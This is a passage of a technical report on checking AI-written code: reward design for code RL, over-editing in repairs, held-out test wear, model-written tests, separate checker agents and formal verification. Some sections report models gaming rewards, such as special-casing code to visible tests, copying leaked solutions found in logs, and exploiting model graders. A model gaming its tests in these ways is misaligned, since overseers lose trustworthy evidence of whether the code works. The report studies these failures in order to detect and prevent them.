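A common problem on hard tasks is that every program in a group may fail, so an all-or-nothing reward has no effect. An obvious solution is to give a reward for each test passed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, using 3,521 training problems, groups of 16 programs and 768 steps. They trained with GRPO and a related method, RLOO, which compares each program with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

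The table shows pass@1 and pass@16, the chances that one program or at least one of 16 passes, on 403 new problems.

| Model and method | Pass@1, all or nothing | Pass@1, partial reward | Pass@16, all or nothing | Pass@16, partial reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
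| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial rewards sped up early training for the first model with GRPO, but the all-or-nothing reward caught up. The final differences are small for a test set of this size, so they are better evidence that partial rewards don't help than that they do harm. Giving more weight to harder tests didn't help, and neither did starting with partial rewards and switching to the all-or-nothing reward a third of the way through.

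The share of tests a program passes is a poor measure of how close it is to being right. On random lists of three whole numbers from -10 to 10, `two_largest` passes 54% of tests even though it ignores pairs of negative numbers. A version of `right` that returns the smaller of its two products needs only one word changed to be correct, but it passes only 7%. Rewarding programs for the share of tests they pass would therefore favor `two_largest` over the nearly correct version.

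Li and colleagues found the same pattern in real training. In one problem, the program had to compute the product of all but one of the numbers in a grid, modulo a fixed number. A brute-force program that multiplies everything together passed 84% of the tests before it became too slow, so it received a higher reward than a program that took the right approach but contained a mistake.

To measure how common this is, Li and colleagues took 392 tasks on which the model had written no fully correct program and had another model, DeepSeek-R1, sort the failures into near misses and programs with the wrong approach, including ones that overfitted the tests. In 225 of the 392 tasks (57%), the partial reward encouraged at least one program with the wrong approach and discouraged at least one near miss. These effects worked against each other, and a single training step on one of these tasks made the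 model hardly any more likely to write a known correct solution.

A partial reward also makes more false passes possible. A wrong program has to pass every test to earn an all-or-nothing reward, but with a partial reward it only has to pass more tests than the other programs in its group.

### Fixing more than the bug

Tests also don't measure how much code a repair changes, and unnecessary changes can cause regressions. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair Python programs with one faulty line and rewarded them only for passing the tests. They then measured how much code the models changed.

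They report that this reward taught models to edit more. During training, Qwen3.5-4B's average edit grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines after its pass rate had begun to level off. The results on new programs, shown in the table, are less clear. An edit's precision is the share of its changed lines that the repair needed.

| Qwen3.5-4B | Before training | Trained on tests only | PreciseCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
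| Repairs that pass the tests | 36.5% | 55.1% | 55.3% |
| Lines edited per program | 15.3 | 13.8 | 3.0 |
| Precision of edits | 35.8% | 30.0% | 64.9% |
| Correct programs left unchanged | 30.6% | 19.3% | 48.0% |
| Correct programs broken | 19.3% | 17.8% | 13.5% |

Training on tests alone slightly reduced the average size of edits on new programs. A 9-billion-parameter model also made smaller edits after training, while a 27-billion-parameter model made slightly larger ones. The effect was clearer when Zhan and colleagues asked the models to fix programs that had no bug. After training on tests, all three models were more likely to change these programs. They also broke fewer of them, so the extra changes were mostly unnecessary rather than harmful, as far as the tests could show.

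PreciseCoder adds a second reward for making only the necessary changes. For each fault, it takes the known repair, swaps in the model's own edit for that fault and runs the tests. If they pass, the model gets credit for the fault, and the credit shrinks as the number of unnecessary lines grows. The tests count for two thirds of the total reward and the new score for one third. The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it works. Simpler methods that penalise large edits also made edits smaller, but they lowered the pass rate, in one case from 55.1% to 38.1%.

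PreciseCoder's models were more likely to leave correct programs unchanged, even though the training data contained none. They also solved more issues on SWE-bench Verified with smaller patches, despite training only on single-line bugs. The method needs a known repair for each program. It limits how much a model changes the original code, but it uses the same tests to decide whether an edit works, so it can't detect a wrong repair that passes them.

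### Tests that have to keep up with the model

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward will keep working as models improve, because tests only approximate what the user wants. Training on test results helps a weak model because most of its errors are obvious. A stronger model's programs pass more often, and the tests miss a larger share of the remaining errors. The reward then stops being informative or starts to encourage the wrong behaviour, so developers have to keep improving the checks and retraining.

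The Qwen Team expects no single kind of check to solve this because each has a weakness. Tests are easy to run in large numbers and hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. Language models can evaluate more of it and are also easy to run at scale, but a model in training can learn to exploit them. Human experts judge well and are hard to fool, but there are too few of them to grade millions of programs.

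Developers need to track which shortcuts earn reward. The team reviewed logs of one of its own models on training tasks, of which the model solved 60.0% overall. In the 30% of logs with signs of fitting code to visible tests, it solved only 51.6% of the tasks, which agrees with Wu, Li and colleagues' finding that special-casing rarely passes hidden tests. The model had found a copy of the solution in only 4.3% of logs, but it solved 72.3% of those tasks. Training would therefore encourage copying solutions and mostly discourage fitting code to visible tests. These figures are correlations, however, and agents may overfit more often on tasks they find hard.

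Zhang's experiment showed no sign of the process that *The Verification Horizon* predicts, since the share of false passes stayed level even at 800 steps. But the paper's argument is about models that become much stronger, and Zhang's barely improved. Iyengar's results are more relevant, because they show that wrong programs from stronger models pass weak tests more often.

Zhang also reports evidence that judging programs gets harder as the models that write them improve. Two frontier models, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read programs by the small trained models without running them and tried to tell false passes from correct programs. On Zhang's measure, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, GPT-5.6 scored about 0.96 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 0.89. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 when it judged its own programs.

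The model probably wasn't favouring its own work, since another strong model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, did no better on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programs. Each of them scored between 0.59 and 0.64 on both models' work. Stronger models' errors seem to be harder to detect, whichever model checks for them. The comparison covers two models on one set of short problems, and Zhang doesn't treat it as a general law. If the pattern holds, a developer can't rely on the best available model to grade its own successor, and each improved model will need tests that its predecessor didn't.

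## Hidden tests, stronger tests and proofs

To guard against a wrong program passing its tests, developers can keep some tests back, add tests aimed at the program's mistakes, have somebody else write the tests, or prove the program correct.

### How held-out tests wear out

Suppose a program is right on 80% of the inputs it will receive, and a tester draws 100 held-out tests at random from those inputs. The program passes 80 of them on average, with a standard deviation of four. The score is an unbiased estimate because the tests did not influence the code.

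Choosing a program by its score makes the estimate too high. If 20 programs are each right on 80% of inputs and fail independently, the best of them scores about 87% on average, and the best of 100 scores nearly 90%. Real programs for the same task tend to fail on similar inputs, which makes the overestimate smaller. Testing the chosen program once on new held-out tests removes it.

Feedback can do more harm than selection. Suppose the tester tells the builder only whether each version scored higher than the last. After k answers there are 2^k possible sequences of answers, so the builder could end up with any of 2^k programs. The union bound then gives the number of random held-out tests the final program must pass, with no failures, to rule out a failure probability of 1% or more at the 95% level:

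| Yes-or-no answers given | Possible final programs | Held-out tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | about 300 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 990 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | about 7,200 |

Each yes-or-no answer requires about 69 more tests. An exact score requires more, because a score out of 1,000 can take 1,001 values and so gives about as much information as ten yes-or-no answers. These figures are for the worst case, and the extra tests may not be needed if the builder uses the feedback to understand the task.

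In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published the reusable holdout, a method for reusing a held-out set. When an analyst requests a score, the method compares the scores on the visible and hidden data. If they are close, it returns the visible score, which the analyst could have calculated anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added. The hidden data loses its reliability mainly through requests that reveal a gap, so it can be used for many more requests in total.

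The method assumes that both sets of tests come from the same distribution. Held-out tests for code are often harder by design, as in SpecBench, so even a program that doesn't exploit the visible tests would score lower on the held-out ones, and the method would keep releasing hidden scores.

### Adding failing inputs until none is left

Another approach gives the builder every failing input and relies on a supply of new ones. Armando Solar-Lezama used it in Sketch, a system that completes partly written programs, and called it counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

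1. A synthesiser finds a program that passes the current tests.
2. A checker looks for an input on which that program is wrong.
3. If there is one, the input and its right answer join the suite, and the process returns to step 1.
4. If the checker establishes that there is none, the program is correct.

Here is the loop on the largest-product task, starting from the four handwritten tests, with a synthesiser that tries simple programs first:

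| Round | Program | Failing input | Program returns | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `two_largest` | [-10, -9, 1] | -9 | 90 |
| 2 | If the first two numbers are negative, their product; otherwise `two_largest` | [1, -10, -9] | -9 | 90 |
| 3 | If the two smallest numbers are negative, their product; otherwise `two_largest` | [-2, -1, 5, 6] | 2 | 30 |
| 4 | `right` | None | | |

The suite grows from four tests to seven. Each new test rules out the current program and every other program that gets that input wrong, so the loop never repeats an earlier mistake.

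The loop needs a checker that covers the whole input range. The program in round 3 is correct on every list of two or three numbers, so a checker that tried all 9,261 lists of three would have accepted it.

Testing `right` on every list of up to six numbers is enough to cover lists of any length. If `right` failed on a longer list, it would also fail on a list of at most six numbers that kept only the two smallest, the two largest and the pair with the largest product. It would return the same answer for both lists, and that answer would be too small for both. With whole numbers from -10 to 10, there are about 90 million lists of up to six numbers, which a computer can try. Covering all whole numbers takes a proof, such as the argument near the start of the report.

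Most programs have no such checker. If a fuzzer replaces it, the loop ends when the fuzzer runs out of time without finding a failure, which is only statistical evidence that the program is correct. Each round also gives a bad program another chance to pass. If a program fails on 1% of inputs, keeping the overall risk of accepting it at 5% over ten rounds takes about 530 new random tests per round, compared with 300 for a single round. The repair loop that refined patches against a generated test had no checker and produced more wrong patches than right ones.

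### How well models write tests

For ordinary software, new test cases have to come from a person or, increasingly, a model. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents write such tests, using 619 issues from SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE. The agents read each issue and wrote tests for it. The researchers ran those tests on the faulty code, the developers' fix, and an average of 45 correct and 89 wrong patches per issue that other agents had written.

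Under the strictest score, an issue counts only if the tests fail on the faulty code, pass on the developers' fix, accept every correct patch and reject every wrong one. The best of 12 agent set-ups met all four conditions on 9.21% of issues (95% interval 7.0% to 11.5%).

| Agent's model | Tests fail on the faulty code and pass on the developers' fix | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | No mistakes on any patch |
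|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |

The last column is a harsh standard because tests that classified each of 134 patches correctly 99% of the time, independently, would get them all right on only about a quarter of issues. The middle columns are closer to everyday use. If half of an agent's patches are correct, filtering them at GPT-5.6-Sol's rates would raise the share of correct patches to about 81% but discard half of the correct ones.

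Lu and colleagues also chose hard issues by removing those that a panel of test-writing agents consistently reproduced, so the rates for ordinary issues should be higher. They labelled a patch correct if it passed the benchmark's official tests, which can be wrong. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.6-Sol's tests rejected 66% of the patches labelled correct. Some of these rejections were probably justified, because the TestJack audit refuted 43.5% of accepted patches on the same benchmark.

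An issue in the web server Caddy shows how hard it is to label patches correct or wrong. Caddy failed to start if its configuration listed several default addresses. The agent's tests ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check. They also required an error for an empty list, which the official tests do not. The issue doesn't mention the order or the empty list. As a result, the agent's tests accepted a patch labelled wrong and rejected one labelled correct.

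Tests written by models can catch more bugs than existing human tests when the model is told what the bug is. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tests for 29 real bugs in Python projects. Its tests caught 20 and the human-written tests caught five, although the two had similar coverage. With only 29 bugs, the true catch rates could plausibly range from 49% to 85% for the model's tests and from 6% to 36% for the human tests.

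The comparison favored the model, which saw the description of each bug and the change that fixed it, while the people had written their tests before the bug or without reference to it. Every bug in the sample had at least one failing test in its repository, so the figure of five apparently leaves out tests that developers wrote for the bug itself. The result supports using a model to write a regression test when somebody fixes a bug, but it doesn't show that a model would have found these bugs first.

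### Training a model to break its own programs

A model can write tests that expect wrong outputs, or tests so easy that incorrect programs pass them. Rewarding it for tests that agree with a reference solution deals with the first problem but encourages the second. Rewarding only tests that also make an incorrect program fail deals with both, but a weak model almost never earns that reward and so learns nothing.

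Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, used two stages to train a model to write tests. In the first, the model earned a reward for a test if the reference solution passed it. Once the reference solution passed about 75% of the tests, the model earned a reward only if a wrong program it had recently written also failed the test. The model practised writing programs throughout, so its tests had to catch its latest mistakes.

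After training, the model wrote several programs per problem and one test for each. The researchers submitted the program that passed the most of these tests. The results for a 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of contest problems were as follows:

| Training | TACO, one attempt | TACO, chosen by own tests | LiveCodeBench, one attempt | LiveCodeBench, chosen by own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
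| None | 14.4% | 18.7% | 28.6% | 43.0% |
| Fixed examples of programs and tests | 18.9% | 27.3% | 32.1% | 44.7% |
| Two stages | 24.1% | 35.4% | 37.0% | 48.8% |

The two-stage model was best throughout, but better tests explain only part of its lead. On TACO, choosing programs by the model's own tests added 4 points before training and 11 after. On LiveCodeBench it added 14 points before training and 12 after, so the whole improvement there came from better programs.

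Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on how often this kind of choice goes wrong. With N programs and K tests, the chance of choosing a wrong program is at most

(N - 1) × exp(-K(δ - α)² / 2)

where α is the chance that a test requires a wrong answer and δ is the chance that a test catches a given wrong program. At least one program has to be right, and δ must be larger than α. The limit falls quickly with more tests, but it starts high. With 16 programs and a margin of 0.2 between δ and α, it takes about 285 tests to bring the limit down to 5%. With the 16 tests used on TACO, the limit is above 100% and so says nothing.

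The proof also assumes that the tests are independent of one another. That assumption fails if the model misreads the problem, because it will then tend to make the same mistake in every test.

### One author, one misreading

The largest-product task is to find the largest product of "any two" numbers in a list. An author who thinks the same number may count twice writes a program that returns 25 for [3, 5, 2], then writes a test that requires 25, so the program passes. More tests or higher coverage won't help as long as the same author supplies the expected answers.

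Suppose one reader in five misreads the task in the same way. If one person writes both the code and the tests, a wrong program passes 20% of the time. If one person writes the code and another independently writes the tests, both make the mistake 4% of the time. In another 32% of cases only one of them does, and the disagreement between code and tests reveals the mistake.

That calculation treats every task as equally confusing. If nobody misreads half of the tasks and 40% of people misread the other half, the average is still one in five, but two separate readers make the same mistake 8% of the time rather than 4%. Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment found this effect in programs. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions from one specification, and as many as eight versions failed on the same input. Two copies of one language model have even more in common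 than two students do.

Sion and April propose separating the agent that builds a program from the agent that checks it. A person first approves a list of what the checker must demonstrate. The checker then writes tests from the specification alone and freezes them before it sees any code. After that it reads the code and adds tests for mutants that survive the existing ones. The builder learns which input failed and which requirement the program broke, but never sees the test.

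In the trial with planted faults described earlier, the checker's tests detected 95.4% of the faults, and the builder's own tests detected 85.1%. Of the 46 faults, 11 were easier for the checker to detect, one was easier for the builder, and the other 34 showed no difference. In one service, a key that stops a retried payment from charging twice had to belong to the user, not to the login session. The builder wrote this correctly but never tested it, so the faulty version passed the builder's tests every time.

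The tests written before the checker saw the code made more detections than the later tests. Across the runs, 27 detections came only from the earlier tests, seven only from the later ones, and 186 from both. The first stage also produced at least one question about the specification in 91% of runs.

The trial can't show whether separation catches a shared misreading, because the builder's programs were all correct. Using another company's model (GPT-5.5 in place of Claude Sonnet 5.5) brought no gain, but the trial compared only one model from each company, so that result could reflect the models' abilities as much as their independence.

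Some of the checker's tests were also wrong. A team that released a program only when every test passed would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Most of these failures came from a fault in the researchers' test runner, but after they fixed it the number was still eight. Removing the tests that failed on the reference program cut the number to two, but a real project has no reference program, so a person has to read the disputed tests.

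### What a proof covers

A proof covers every input at once. The programmer writes the specification as a logical formula, and a program called a verifier accepts the code only with a proof that the formula holds for every allowed input. In Dafny, a language built for this, the largest-product task needs two lines, where `r` is the result and `|xs|` the length of the list:

```dafny
ensures exists i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |xs| && r == xs[i] * xs[j]
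ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |xs| ==> r >= xs[i] * xs[j]
```

The result must be the product of some pair, and no pair may have a larger product. `two_largest` cannot be proved correct because it violates the second condition on [-10, -9, 1].

Proving a loop correct requires an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. For example, a program can reverse the digits of a whole number by moving them one at a time from one variable to another. Its invariant is that appending the remaining digits in reverse order to those already moved gives the right answer. When no digits remain, the moved digits are the answer, however long the number was.

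A verifier can also model the computer's limited arithmetic, which Bentley's proof of binary search left out. The system described next treats any addition that could overflow as a possible failure, and the proof must show that the overflow never happens.

### How often models produce proofs

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on about a thousand contest problems in Rust, with one attempt at each task. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote working code from the description 97.5% of the time and a good formal specification 57.2% of the time. Given a correct specification and working code, it produced an accepted proof 13.8% of the time. It did all three from the description alone on 6.8% of problems.

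Five months later, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, translated the same problems into Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 then proved all 1,325 theorems for all 1,007 problems, so the proofs were no longer the obstacle. A typical proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792.

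Serbanuta and colleagues make the verifier they tested, but Lean checked each proof mechanically, so the result doesn't depend much on their judgement. The two studies also differ in that the agents could submit each proof up to 40 times and run Lean between submissions, while GPT-5.5 had one attempt. The change of verifier seems to matter less, since Opus 5.5 also proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest proofs under the benchmark's original verifier.

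Scores on DafnyBench, where a model fills in missing proof steps, rose more gradually. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports about 68% for the best model in the original study and 89% for the best model in a later one. *AxDafny* (2026) reports 92.7% for an agent. All of these tasks use short programs and supply the specification.

### The wrong specification

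Without the first of the two Dafny lines, the wrong program `squares`, which passed both property tests, also has a valid proof.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) looked for specifications with such gaps. It reran an earlier method in which a model first writes a program in Dafny and then translates it. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the method's programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of those had no `ensures` line, so the verifier had checked only that they were well formed and would finish, not that their answers were correct.

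Only 1.9% met the researchers' requirement that an `ensures` line refer to a rule in a separate specification. This requirement checks only form, so it can reject a program with a sound specification written directly into its code and accept one with a meaningless rule. The researchers' system meets the requirement by design, yet 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems and 14.8% on another. Most of those failures probably come from specifications that allow incorrect programs, though some may come from faulty tests.

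Expert specifications can be wrong too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a set of 161 tasks adapted from HumanEval, each with a human-written formal specification, and found 80 of the specifications arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. The benchmark accepts a model's specification only if it is provably equivalent to the reference, so a correct one fails whenever the reference is wrong. The best agent succeeded on 59 of the 161 tasks under this rule, compared with one task in the original study. On tasks with sound references, agents succeeded up to 96.2% of the time.

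In Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), *SWE-Proof*, the same difficulty shows up in real repositories. The researchers wrote formal specifications for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and compared how many issues Claude Opus 4.8 resolved, as judged by the hidden tests:

| What the agent had | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| The issue and the code | 85.0% |
| A verifier, for which it wrote its own specification | 84.8% |
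| The issue, the code and the places to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 95.1% |

The figures for runs with a verifier are averages over three verifiers. Writing its own specification did not help the agent, and only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit by language models. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification covered only some of the required behaviour.

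A correct specification may help partly because it contains extra information. The people who wrote it could see the developers' fix and the hidden tests, and they adjusted it until code that satisfied it would pass those tests. Some of the tests require behaviour that the issue never mentions. A structured specification in plain English raised the rate further, to 97.8%.

Ma and colleagues argue that only the formal version guards against wrong patches. When models searched for inputs on which the patches written from the English version behaved differently from the developers' fix, the rate fell to 80.0%. The formal patches lost only 0.9 points, but the two losses are hard to compare because the formal patches were checked differently. A verifier tested a translated model of the changed code against the specification, and language models judged whether the Python patch matched it.

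The same search for differences overturned 134 (32%) of the 425 patches that had passed the hidden tests without any specification. As in the audits of accepted patches, a difference from the developers' fix isn't always an error.

A proof about a large project also has to assume something about the code it doesn't cover. Ma and colleagues proved only the changed functions correct. They wrote assumptions about how the functions these call behave, and tested those assumptions on many generated inputs. A wrong assumption could make the proof worthless, so part of the guarantee still depends on testing.

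### Faults around verified code

zlib is a widely used library for compressing data. According to Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI converted it to Lean on its own, passed the test suite and proved the code correct. One of the main theorems covers any data smaller than a gigabyte: compressing it and then decompressing the result gives back the original. By itself, a pair of programs that return their input unchanged would satisfy this theorem. It also covers only files that the library's own compressor produced, and an attacker can send others.

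kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when an agent attacked this code with fuzzers for 19 hours. In about 106 million runs, it found no memory faults in the code written in Lean. It did find two faults nearby.

One bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is the largest number a 64-bit computer can hold, the sum wraps round to 23, so the program reserves 23 bytes and then reads far more data into them. This is the same kind of mistake as the one in Java's binary search, and it affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

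CompCert's record is similar, since Csmith found wrong code only outside the proved stages. Engineers who rely on a proof therefore need to list what it leaves out and fuzz those parts.

The proof checker can also be at fault. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that gave one answer in Lean's logic and another when compiled. That mismatch was enough to derive a contradiction and, from it, any theorem. The false proof relied on an optional feature that trusts the compiler. Lean lists that dependence on request, and the acceptance check that Serbanuta and colleagues used rejects any proof that depends on the feature. Lean's developers have since fixed the fault.
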